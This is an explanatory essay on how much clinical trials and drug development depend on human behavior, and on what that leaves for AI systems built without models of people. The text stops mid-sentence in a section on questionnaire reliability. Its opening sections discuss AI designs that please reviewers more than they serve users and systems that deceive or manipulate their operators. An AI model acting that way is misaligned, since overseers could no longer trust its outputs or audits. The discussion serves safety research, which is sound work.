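# How far clinical trials depend on human behavior, and what that leaves for an AI built without models of people

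## Drug trials and the proposal for AI without models of people

A clinical trial is an experiment in which people take a treatment, or a comparison such as an inert pill, so that researchers can measure what the treatment does. Regulators normally require trials before a company may sell a new drug, and the trials come at the end of a program that begins with chemistry, cell cultures and animals. The drug acts on participants' bodies, but participants also decide whether to enroll, whether to take the pills, whether to return for the next visit, and how to rate their pain when a nurse asks.

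These decisions matter to a proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of its researchers want to build AI that knows as little as possible about human psychology and behavior, because such a system could not easily manipulate or mislead people. A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, choose, feel or judge, and a human-model-free AI is one that its designers have kept as free of such representations as they can. Medicine looks like a good use for this kind of AI, since a drug's effects on the body depend on chemistry. How far could it get in making a medicine before it needed to know about human psychology? Psychiatric drugs would make the question too easy. Painkillers, cholesterol pills and antivirals are a better test, because nothing about the disease itself requires anyone to study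 the mind.

### The case for leaving people out

The best-known statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019). Their first concern is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has models of people. Suppose engineers want an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks, to design a mass transit system for a new city. They test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, a design's looking good is fair evidence that it is good, because the system had only knowledge of transit to work with. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that pleases reviewers more than it serves passengers, and bad designs that look good may be easier to find than good ones.

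Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them, so the audit is less independent. They compare it to a student who studies past tests instead of the material; a higher score is then weaker evidence of what the student knows. Leaving out human models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Reviewers who reject a flawed design and then adjust the system will, over many rounds, favor versions whose flaws they fail to notice. This selection happens only between rounds, whereas a system with a human model can optimize against its reviewers all the time.

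The other main concern is that a correct theory of safe AI can still be programmed wrongly, and then it matters what the faulty system knows. If a bug flips the sign of the system's objective, the result could be a disaster when the objective is about human preferences, but only wasted computing time when it is about solving puzzles. A faulty system that hides its activity or deceives its operators will do it better with a good psychological model of what they tend to overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. A system that accurately encodes human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. More speculatively, Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts, although they think the added risk of such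 parts is small.

*HumanLLM* (2026) illustrates how close modeling people is to manipulating them. The project trained language models to imitate human cognitive patterns, including deference to authority, reciprocity and conformity. The models were intended for role-playing, companion software and social research, and the paper advises against using them for automated negotiation, political messaging or customer manipulation. It doesn't measure harm from these uses, but the same representation of deference to authority would be as useful to a swindler as to a social scientist.

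### What a science-only system could be for

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people, but he notes that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about things outside it.

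Hubinger's larger doubt is that confining an advanced system to science might "massively limit the applicability" of that system. STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, since its safety comes from not thinking about humans. It might even speed up dangerous technology without a matching gain in safety. Hubinger weighs these concerns against the value of solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding, which might lead to cures for major illnesses. Predicting how a protein folds is a problem in physics and chemistry, but developing a cure also requires showing that it works in patients.

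Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded a version of the same difficulty. They write that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well, because people would have to translate each useful goal into a well-specified task that makes no reference to people. Explicit specifications are fragile and tend to leave out things people care about. Systems with human models may also do some tasks better.

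Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued this point much more strongly in reply. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want cuts that number in half. Picking out the behavior people want therefore takes a great many bits, and a system that has received and correctly understood them knows a lot about people, whether or not anyone built a human model into it. By this argument, a system without that knowledge is limited in how useful it can be. Shah also objected that developers who accept this limit will fall behind those who do not, unless there is strong global coordination or one developer is far ahead.

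When Shah and Garrabrant discussed the proposal in 2021, they disagreed less than this suggests. Shah readily agreed that some superhuman science is possible without human models, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example. He also favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he doubted that an AI could learn good scientific reasoning in general without learning it from people, and he worried that a far more capable system with goals of its own could quickly find out about humans even if its training had left them out. Garrabrant did not claim that the approach would probably work. He thought it was neglected, and his main reason for it had changed since 2019. He now thought that, with enough effort, overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He had much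 less hope that they could tell innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones, so he thought it safest to keep the system from thinking about people at all.

Shah's counting argument applies unevenly across drug development. The instruction "Block this enzyme and leave that one alone" contains very little information about human wishes, and a chemist can write it down, whereas "Design a study that tired, busy patients will finish" contains a great deal of such information.

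Other proposals restrict an AI's goals or outputs rather than its knowledge of people. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a Scientist AI that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, its training data attribute claims to their sources so that it can separate what is true from what somebody merely said. Making that distinction takes some understanding of people as speakers. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an Engineer AI that can only produce engineering devices, each with a theory that humans can check. This system still needs enough common ground with its users to discuss what the device is for, so Kumar and Garrabrant's specification problem also applies to it, despite its much narrower purpose.

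### Whether training can leave a subject out

Leading language models learn from human writing, so they pick up models of people by default. An AI without such models would need different training data, and there is some evidence that filtering the data can keep a model from learning a chosen subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or hid them from it. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At the largest size, hiding the tokens left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.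 The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

The ignorance can also be hard to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on biology with weapons uses out of the training data, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Both results favor deciding early, as Kumar and Garrabrant also recommend. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

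Psychology is harder to filter out of training data than medicine, because medical text has its own vocabulary, while assumptions about what people want and believe appear throughout novels, emails, news reports and the methods sections of biology papers. The models in Rathi and Radford's experiments were also small by the standards of 2026. And filtering controls only what a model learns in training, not what it may later infer from the material users give it, which in drug development could include the records of thousands of patients.

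### From molecule to approved drug

Drug development begins with the preclinical stage, the work done before the first dose in a person. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in laboratory dishes and in animals. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national drug regulator, for permission to test it in people. As FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, explains, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, and the protocols, or detailed study plans. Reviewers have 30 days to answer. They can stop a trial from starting if it exposes volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the investigators are not qualified, or if the materials for volunteers are misleading. The review therefore requires an understanding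 of people even before the first dose, because a reviewer can judge whether a leaflet misleads only by considering how people will read it.

The clinical stage, testing in people, has three phases before approval. Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are given to patients with that cancer. Researchers start with a dose based on animal data and raise it step by step to find out how much the body tolerates and how the drug acts in it. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease, over months to two years. It provides the first signs of benefit and more safety data, but is usually too small to establish whether the drug works. Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and can also reveal side effects that are too rare or slow to appear in the smaller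 studies. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. After approval, phase 4 studies follow several thousand more patients.

The FDA recently changed how much confirmation it expects. Its guide still tells companies to bring two large controlled trials, but *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its center for biological products. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Companies are nevertheless getting advice on planning for it, for instance in Clinical Supply Leader's December 2026 trade column *The "Super-Pivotal"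 Trial And Clinical Supply*.

The change could make a human-model-free AI more useful, because Prasad and Makary's list of acceptable confirmatory evidence includes mechanistic science and animal models, which such a system might help produce. But where one trial replaces two, there is no second trial to expose any distortion that patients' behavior introduces into the first.

### How a trial isolates the effect of a drug

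In a trial of a new painkiller for knee arthritis, researchers use a random-number generator to assign each volunteer to the drug or to a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. Without the placebo group, patients' reports of feeling better would prove little, because pain comes and goes, people tend to seek help when it is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. Randomization makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Blinding keeps patients, staff and assessors from knowing who receives which pill, so that hopes and expectations should affect both groups equally. The researchers also choose the endpoint in advance. This is the measurement by which they will judge the trial, such as average pain on a scale from 0 to 10 after twelve weeks.

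Such a trial is a fairly good audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, because an AI that designed the molecule cannot improve the pain scores by arguing well for its design. But randomization guarantees similar groups only at the start. Afterwards, people in one group may skip more pills than people in the other, leave the trial sooner, or guess which pill they are taking.

Intention-to-treat analysis deals with part of this. It compares participants by the group to which chance assigned them, whatever they took. Suppose the painkiller does nothing for pain but causes nausea. Each group has 100 people, of whom 80 would finish with a pain score of 5 and 20 frailer people with a score of 8, so both groups average 5.6. The nausea leads the 20 frail people in the drug group to stop taking their pills. If the researchers count only those who kept taking them, the drug group averages 5.0 against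 5.6 for placebo, and a useless drug appears to relieve pain. If they keep everyone in the assigned group, the averages are equal again. However, this analysis measures the effect of being offered the drug, which is smaller than the effect of taking it when the drug works but some people don't take it. Researchers also need final scores from the people who stopped.

How many patients does the trial need? For two groups of equal size and an endpoint that is an average, the standard formula is

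n per group = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, roughly how far a typical patient's score is from the group average. The true difference between the group averages that the trial should be able to detect is δ. The value z₁ sets the protection against false alarms and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% limit. The value z₂ sets the power, which is the probability that the trial detects a difference of size δ if there is one, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

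The formula comes from the chance variation in the difference between two averages. The typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is σ√(2/n). Researchers declare an effect when the observed difference exceeds z₁ standard errors. For the observed difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be z₂ standard errors above it, so δ = (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the formula.

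If pain scores have σ = 2 and the drug lowers pain by δ = 1 point, then n = 2 × (2.80)² × 4 / 1, or about 63 patients per group. If the drug lowers pain by only half a point, δ² falls to 0.25 and n quadruples to about 251.

The measured effect can halve even when the drug's chemistry stays the same. If half the drug group never takes the pills, a drug that improves pain scores by 1 point in those who take it shows an average difference of about 0.5 under intention-to-treat analysis. A trial with 63 patients per group would then have a power of about 29% and would miss a working drug more often than not. More scatter in the scores also makes a real effect harder to detect. If patients use the pain scale inconsistently and the standard deviation σ rises from 2 to 2.5, the trial needs about 98 patients per group instead of 63.

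### Three meanings of dependence

To say that a step in drug development "depends on human behavior" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for an AI without human models. It helps to put three separate questions to each step:

1. Does the result depend on behavior?
2. Does doing the step well require predicting behavior?
3. Do the data it produces reveal behavior?

The answers to the three questions often differ. In a trial of a daily cholesterol pill, a laboratory machine measures cholesterol in blood samples. The result depends on behavior, since patients who skip the pill will show less change. Running the machine requires no predictions about people, but the data reveal a little about them, because a level that falls and then climbs back suggests that a patient has stopped taking the drug. For generating the random list that assigns patients to groups, the answer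 to all three questions is no. Writing the information leaflet for volunteers does require predicting how people will read it, but the finished leaflet contains no records of what any patient did.

Calculating a trial's sample size can require a prediction about human behavior. Any computer can evaluate the formula, but somebody has to supply δ and σ, and for the knee trial a good value of δ includes a guess about how many people will take their pills.

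An AI without models of people can still do its part when a trial's result depends on human behavior but the AI's step doesn't require predicting that behavior. People can run the trial, though the results will be noisier and more patients will be needed. When doing the step well does require prediction, people or some other system must take over, which is the limit on usefulness that Kumar and Garrabrant conceded and Shah stressed.

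Data that reveal behavior raise a safety problem instead. A human-model-free AI could subtract one column of pain scores from another, since this requires no knowledge of psychology. But the full file behind those columns may show how thousands of people describe discomfort, when they forget a dose and what they complain of before they quit. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles leak a little information about the people who set them. A trial database leaks far more, so designers should sometimes keep the system away from a step it could easily do.

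## Work that can be done before the first human dose

Most preclinical work concerns molecules, cells and animals, so this is where an AI without human models should be most useful. People still affect the work, mostly through the data that go into it. The main tasks, in their usual order, are these:

| Task | What goes in | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Gene activity in diseased tissue, genetic data, scientific papers, patients' records | Deciding who has the disease; choosing what to study and write down |
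| Designing a molecule | The target's three-dimensional structure, data on how known molecules bind | Requirements, such as a pill instead of an injection |
| Predicting absorption and toxicity | Chemical structures, tests on cells and liver extracts | Assumptions about what patients eat and which other drugs they take |
| Animal studies | Animals with an artificially induced version of the disease | Staff who handle the animals and grade the results |
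| Setting the first human dose | Toxicity and blood levels in animals | Hardly at all until volunteers take the drug |

Rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, went through all five tasks and has since been given to patients. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

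### Choosing a target

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software ranked possible targets. The software started with large-scale measurements of genes and their products in tissue from IPF patients, then added networks of known biological interactions and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. Filters kept only enzymes of a certain class that a small molecule could plausibly block and that other researchers had not already studied heavily. The top candidate was TNIK, an enzyme that is involved in several scarring processes but that nobody had studied as a target in IPF.

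The text brought human behavior into the drug program before anyone had designed a molecule, because papers and grants record what scientists found interesting and what committees agreed to fund. The software projected these trends into the future. Ren and colleagues also tested their method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards, which depended on the choices of scientists and executives. A method that passes this test can find targets that experts like, but those may not be the targets that matter in the disease. Kumar and Garrabrant have a similar worry about an AI whose designs please its reviewers.

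In this case, laboratory experiments provided an independent check. When the researchers suppressed TNIK genetically in lung cells, levels of proteins linked to scarring fell, much as they did under the drug. The scores that ranked TNIK first also mostly describe gene activity and networks, so a system without access to the text might have found it.

Tissue data also depend on people, because a doctor must first decide who has the disease. Doctors can diagnose IPF largely from scans and lung tests. Migraine has no such test, so a search for migraine genes starts from what people say about their headaches. Patients' records depend even more on behavior, since they cover only people who sought care. If the records show fewer heart attacks among people who take a certain vitamin, the reason may be that these people also exercise more. An AI without models of people could calculate the correlation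 but would be poorly equipped to think of that explanation.

Antibiotic research can avoid most of this. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a molecule acts against bacteria, then used it to search large chemical collections and found halicin, a promising antibacterial molecule. The training data for such a network can come entirely from bacteria grown in dishes.

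### Designing the molecule and predicting how the body handles it

Once Insilico had a target, the inputs were almost purely physical. A second program started from crystal structures of the target enzyme, TNIK, which show where its atoms sit. The researchers set it to design molecules that would fill the pocket where the enzyme normally binds ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy. A good design also had to form a hydrogen bond at one particular point and reach into a water-repelling cavity at the back of the pocket. Chemists then made the most promising molecules and measured how well they blocked the enzyme.

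The early molecules bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs. Liver extracts broke them down quickly, they dissolved poorly, and they interfered with the liver enzymes that clear many other medicines. Further rounds of design dealt with these faults and produced rentosertib, which inhibited TNIK more strongly than any other enzyme Ren and colleagues tested. People affect this work only through the requirements the drug must meet. Interference with liver enzymes is a problem because patients take other medicines, but a chemist can turn that into a numerical limit that the AI can use without a model of people.

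Ren and colleagues put the time from target discovery to a candidate drug at roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports an average of 12 to 18 months for its programs, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, with 60 to 200 molecules made for each program. There is reason for some caution about such timelines. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics of an earlier AI-designed inhibitor of the enzyme DDR1 objected that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model. That program also relied on a good deal of existing knowledge about the target.

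### Animal studies and the first dose

Ren and colleagues gave mice bleomycin, a chemical that scars the lungs, and then treated them for two weeks. The lowest dose reduced the scarred area by more than 50% compared with untreated mice, and the two higher doses reduced it by more than 75%. In rats, an inhaled version improved forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air that can be forced out of the lungs after a full breath. Technicians usually measure FVC in an anesthetized rat, using a machine that fills and empties its lungs, so the result doesn't depend on the animal's effort. One of the measures of scarring was a graded score, which still requires some human judgment.

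Studies in mice avoid the problem of patients forgetting doses or withdrawing. But they also leave out human biology, and chemically scarred mouse lungs are an imperfect model of IPF. Ren and colleagues note that earlier proposed targets for the disease failed to produce effective treatments in people.

The last preclinical task is to choose a safe starting dose, and a common method does this without any information about what people think or want. It takes the highest dose that did animals no harm, scales it by body surface area instead of weight, and divides by a safety factor of ten. Suppose that dose is 50 mg per kilogram in rats. A rat has far more surface for its weight than a person, so the equivalent human dose is about a sixth as large, or 8 mg per kilogram. Dividing by ten gives 0.8 mg per kilogram, or about 48 mg for a 60 kg person.

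Insilico first gave people a tiny intravenous dose of the drug, 100 micrograms. It then ran a placebo-controlled phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, in which single doses rose from 10 to 120 mg. When volunteers took 90 mg after a high-fat meal, the drug's peak level in the blood was 169 nanograms per milliliter, compared with 270 on an empty stomach. Staff can control meals during a phase 1 trial, but not when patients take the drug at home.

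### Rentosertib in patients

The phase 2a trial, a small, early phase 2 study, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account on Springer Nature Communities, the double-blind trial randomly assigned patients to 12 weeks of placebo or of the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The main purpose was to test safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups.

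The lung capacity result drew attention. Forced vital capacity (FVC) rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 who took placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 mL, but combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 249 mL, so this comparison alone does not rule out chance. The trend across doses is some evidence in the drug's favor.

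In people, FVC depends on effort as well as on the lungs. The patient has to breathe in fully and then blow out as hard and as long as possible, and a weak effort lowers the reading. Two patients, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once a day, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. Poor effort, illness or a faulty measurement could have caused the difference. An error of 600 mL in one patient moves the average of a group of 17 by about 35 mL, almost a third of the apparent effect. Insilico therefore also analyzed the results without these two patients.

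Blood tests gave some evidence that did not depend on how hard patients blew. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making the collagen in scar tissue, fell most in the group on 60 mg once a day. They also tended to fall further in patients whose FVC improved more. These analyses were exploratory, but they make it less likely that harder blowing explains the whole result.

Behavior could have affected the trial in other ways. The 30 mg twice-daily and 60 mg once-daily groups were meant to take the same total daily dose, so a difference between them could come from the drug's level in the blood or from forgotten second doses. About half of the patients were also taking an existing IPF drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists diarrhea among the rare side effects, and a patient who had it might guess that the pill was real and perhaps blow harder.

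The trial's pace also depended on people. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but enrollment took up to nine months, and the last patient finished in August 2024, 14 months after the trial began. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company could reach a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

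Phase 3 began in the summer of 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had taken a dose. The trial will compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over the age of 40. Treatment lasts 52 weeks, so even the first patient will not finish until September 2027.

Patients have much more time to stop treatment in a year-long trial. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports on the American part of a 1,177-patient phase 3 trial of another IPF drug. Over 52 weeks, FVC fell by 258 mL on placebo and by 126 mL on the higher dose. Adverse events led 17.1% of the placebo patients and 10.7% of the higher-dose patients to stop treatment.

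Insilico also uses AI to predict and improve the outcomes of its trials. An AI without models of people would be at a disadvantage in that work, because the outcomes depend partly on how patients behave.

### The record of AI-discovered drugs

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the most widely cited count of how AI-discovered drugs perform in trials. Santoro (2026), a critic of the investment boom in this field, summarizes the results. The count covered about two dozen molecules. In phase 1, 80 to 90% succeeded, compared with a historical norm of about half. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is typical for the industry.

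These percentages rest on very few drugs. If four out of ten molecules succeed, for instance, the true success rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that the same analysis found only 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, and 24 drugs whose targets AI had discovered.

*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a newer comparison with similar results. The health data company IQVIA analyzed programs at small and emerging drug companies. Over the latest three-year period, programs that used AI had a phase 1 success rate of 75%, substantially higher than similar programs without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programs had completed phase 3 to compare. The AI group was again small, and success rates across the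 whole industry had not changed from the year before.

The usual explanation for the contrast is that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 also tests whether acting on its target treats the disease. A well-designed molecule can be safe and reach its target, yet fail because blocking that target does little for the disease. Santoro similarly argues that AI is good at chemistry, where the rules are known and data are plentiful, but has barely helped with choosing targets. IQVIA's sample fits this explanation. The largest share of its programs used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew, so there was no particular reason to expect those programs to do better in phase 2.

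A higher success rate in phase 1 gets more drugs through both phases even if the phase 2 rate stays the same. On the older figures, 50 of 100 ordinary candidates would pass phase 1 and 20 would pass phase 2. With an 85% success rate in phase 1 and the same 40% in phase 2, 34 would pass both. Roland points out that if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should fail in phase 2, and this has not happened. But a company decides for itself whether a drug moves on, and a young firm with few other products has an incentive to read its phase 1 results optimistically, so part of the early advantage could reflect such decisions.

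The figures also don't show how much of the failure in phase 2 is biological. For many drugs, this is when patients with the disease start taking doses at home, and their effort or their reports may decide the result. A drug aimed at the wrong target can produce the same disappointing average as a good drug that half the patients skip. Since programs with and without AI test drugs on the same kinds of patients, comparing their success rates does not separate these causes.

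### Zasocitinib and the first approval

No AI-discovered drug has yet won full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last updated on November 18, 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill from the Japanese company Takeda for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had beaten deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target that is sold as Sotyktu. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026).

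Takeda's application is based on phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The FDA accepted it for priority review in September, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) forecasts a decision in mid-March 2027.

Approval may not settle which drug counts as the first discovered by AI. IntuitionLabs recounts that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began work on the drug target TYK2 around 2016 with free energy perturbation. This method simulates the atoms of a molecule and its target to calculate how a small chemical change would alter how strongly they bind. Nimbus also used machine learning, but critics say that physics-based simulation aimed at a known target is not AI discovery.

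Free energy perturbation needs no data about what people think or do, so an AI built without models of people could use it freely. But zasocitinib also benefited from earlier trials in people. Sotyktu, approved in 2022, had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients with psoriasis, whereas rentosertib's phase 3 trial still has to show that blocking TNIK helps patients with IPF.

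## Choosing what to measure: patients' reports and bodily measurements

In the zasocitinib trial, doctors examined patients' skin, and in the rentosertib trial, patients blew into a machine. Neither method would work in a migraine trial, because only the patient knows whether the headache has gone. The company therefore partly determines how much a trial's result depends on behavior when it chooses the endpoint, before anyone enrolls.

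### The range of endpoints

FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a guide for companies, defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person "feels, functions, or survives." It sorts measures of feeling and functioning by where the information comes from: a standardized task, a clinician, an observer such as a parent, or the patient. Together with death and laboratory values, these form a range:

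| Endpoint | Example | Main advantage | Where behavior enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Survival after five years | Hard to dispute | Taking the drug, seeking care |
| Laboratory value | Cholesterol, viral load | Fast and precise | Taking the drug, fasting before a test |
| Performance test | Distance walked in six minutes | Same task for everyone | Effort, practice |
| Clinician's rating | Severity of psoriasis | Trained judgment of visible signs | The rater's standards and expectations |
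| Observer's report | A parent's count of seizures | Works for small children | What the observer notices |
| Patient-reported outcome | Worst pain in the past 24 hours | Direct access to feelings | Understanding, memory, expectation, candor |

Death is hard to misreport, but trials that count deaths must be very large if few patients die. Suppose 2% of the placebo group would die during a trial and the drug prevents a quarter of those deaths. By the sample-size formula for percentages, the trial would need about 10,800 patients per group for 80% power, compared with 63 in the knee trial. Laboratory values change faster and in more patients. But patients can't feel their cholesterol level, so lowering it matters only if a lower level predicts better health later. Researchers call a measurement that stands in for a health outcome a surrogate endpoint.

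Performance tests are useful when patients' daily lives differ, as when some climb stairs every day and others live on one floor. But a patient who walks farther along a hospital corridor may not manage better at home, and patients can score better just by practicing the test.

Clinicians' ratings suit diseases with visible signs. The FDA recommends training the raters and checking that different raters give the same patient similar scores. If possible, raters should not know which treatment a patient receives or which visit they are rating. A doctor who knows a patient has had twelve weeks of treatment may expect to see clearer skin.

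The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but it leaves companies little choice when a treatment's benefit is a feeling. The FDA considers patients' reports likely to be the best measure of pain, itch, shortness of breath and everyday functioning, if the patients can report reliably. It discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. For example, a parent can't know how badly a two-year-old itches but can count how often the child scratches.

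### How many trials ask patients

Kim, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical outcome assessment trends in clinical trials*, searched a large public registry for the names of established questionnaires, rating scales and performance tests. Of 244,440 trials outside cancer that began between 1985 and 2020, 26% named at least one of these instruments, and 78% of those used a patient-reported one. Patient-reported instruments were therefore used in about 20% of all the non-cancer trials and, by the same calculation, about 15% of the cancer trials.

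The share among recent drug trials could be quite different. Use of such instruments outside cancer rose by almost one percentage point a year, and a search for named questionnaires can miss a trial that asks patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. But the registry also covers surgery, devices and behavioral programs.

Many trials ask patients how they feel but rely mainly on other measures to judge the treatment. *Patient-Reported Outcomes in Phase 3 Clinical Trials for Blood Cancers* reviewed 90 trials and found that 66 had a patient-reported endpoint, but only one used it as the primary endpoint. Patients' reports are more prominent in the development of new measures. Most projects in the FDA's program for qualifying outcome measures were patient-reported at the end of 2025 (42 of 67), according to Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026) in *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program,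 and Patient-Focused Drug Development*.

### Three drugs judged by symptoms

Ruxolitinib treats myelofibrosis, a blood cancer in which scar tissue builds up in the bone marrow and the spleen often swells. Patients may have night sweats, itching and bone pain, or feel full after a few bites. The FDA approved the drug in 2011, partly on the basis of COMFORT-I, a placebo-controlled trial with 309 patients. Scans at 24 weeks, which provided the primary endpoint, showed that the spleen had shrunk by at least 35% in 41.9% of patients on ruxolitinib and 0.7% on placebo. Patients also scored their symptoms every day in an electronic diary, and the total score fell by at least half in 45.9% of the ruxolitinib group and 5.3% of the placebo group. The scans make the diary results more credible because a patient's expectation of getting better cannot shrink the spleen.

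Trials of fezolinetant, which the FDA approved in 2023 for hot flushes during menopause, had no such scan. In two trials, SKYLIGHT 1 and SKYLIGHT 2, women recorded the number and severity of their hot flushes. They started with roughly 10 to 12 moderate or severe flushes a day. After 12 weeks, women on the approved dose had about 2.5 fewer a day than women on placebo. But in SKYLIGHT 1 the placebo group also recorded about four fewer a day than at the start, so more than half of the improvement seen with the drug occurred without it.

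FDA guidance on drugs for migraine attacks describes two primary endpoints, both reported by the patient. One is freedom from headache pain two hours after the dose. The other, according to a 2023 FDA draft on endpoints, is improvement in the symptom other than headache pain that the patient named beforehand as the most bothersome, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. In a phase 3 trial of a dissolving rimegepant tablet, 21% of patients on the drug were free of pain at two hours, compared with 11% on placebo, and 35% were free of their most bothersome symptom, compared with 27% on placebo.

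### How researchers build a questionnaire

The FDA generally prefers existing measures, especially for familiar symptoms such as pain. If none fits, researchers have to develop one, and each step of that work is a small study of how people understand and answer questions.

Researchers begin by interviewing patients about how the disease affects their lives. People with knee arthritis might mention pain, stiffness, poor sleep and having to give up gardening. The researchers then look for something that matters to patients and that the drug could change during the trial. A painkiller might reduce pain within twelve weeks without enabling anyone to garden again.

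Developers then test the wording in cognitive interviews, where patients explain what they think a draft question means and how they arrived at their answer. "Do you have pain or stiffness on the stairs?" is a bad question because a patient with only one of the two doesn't know how to answer. *Patient-Reported Outcomes as Endpoints in Clinical Trials of Kidney Transplantation Interventions* (Tong, Oberbauer and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 20 transplant recipients about a questionnaire on taking part in everyday life. The original questions were about how much "trouble" people had with activities, but the recipients preferred positive wording. The FDA also wants developers to include people with weak reading or number skills.

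The recall period is the stretch of time a question asks patients to remember. Patients remember yesterday's pain better than last month's, but daily questions are a burden, and tired patients may answer carelessly. Changing the period from one day to seven can alter the scores so much that the questionnaire is in effect a new one.

Researchers also need a rule for unanswered questions. Suppose a patient reports little difficulty getting out of a chair or crossing the bedroom but skips the question about jogging several blocks. If a program fills the gap with the average of the patient's other answers, it will record that jogging is easy too. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is doubtful because a patient who can't jog might skip the question.

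To test reliability, researchers give the questionnaire twice, perhaps a week or two apart, to patients whose condition has not changed. They then calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient, which in its simplest form is

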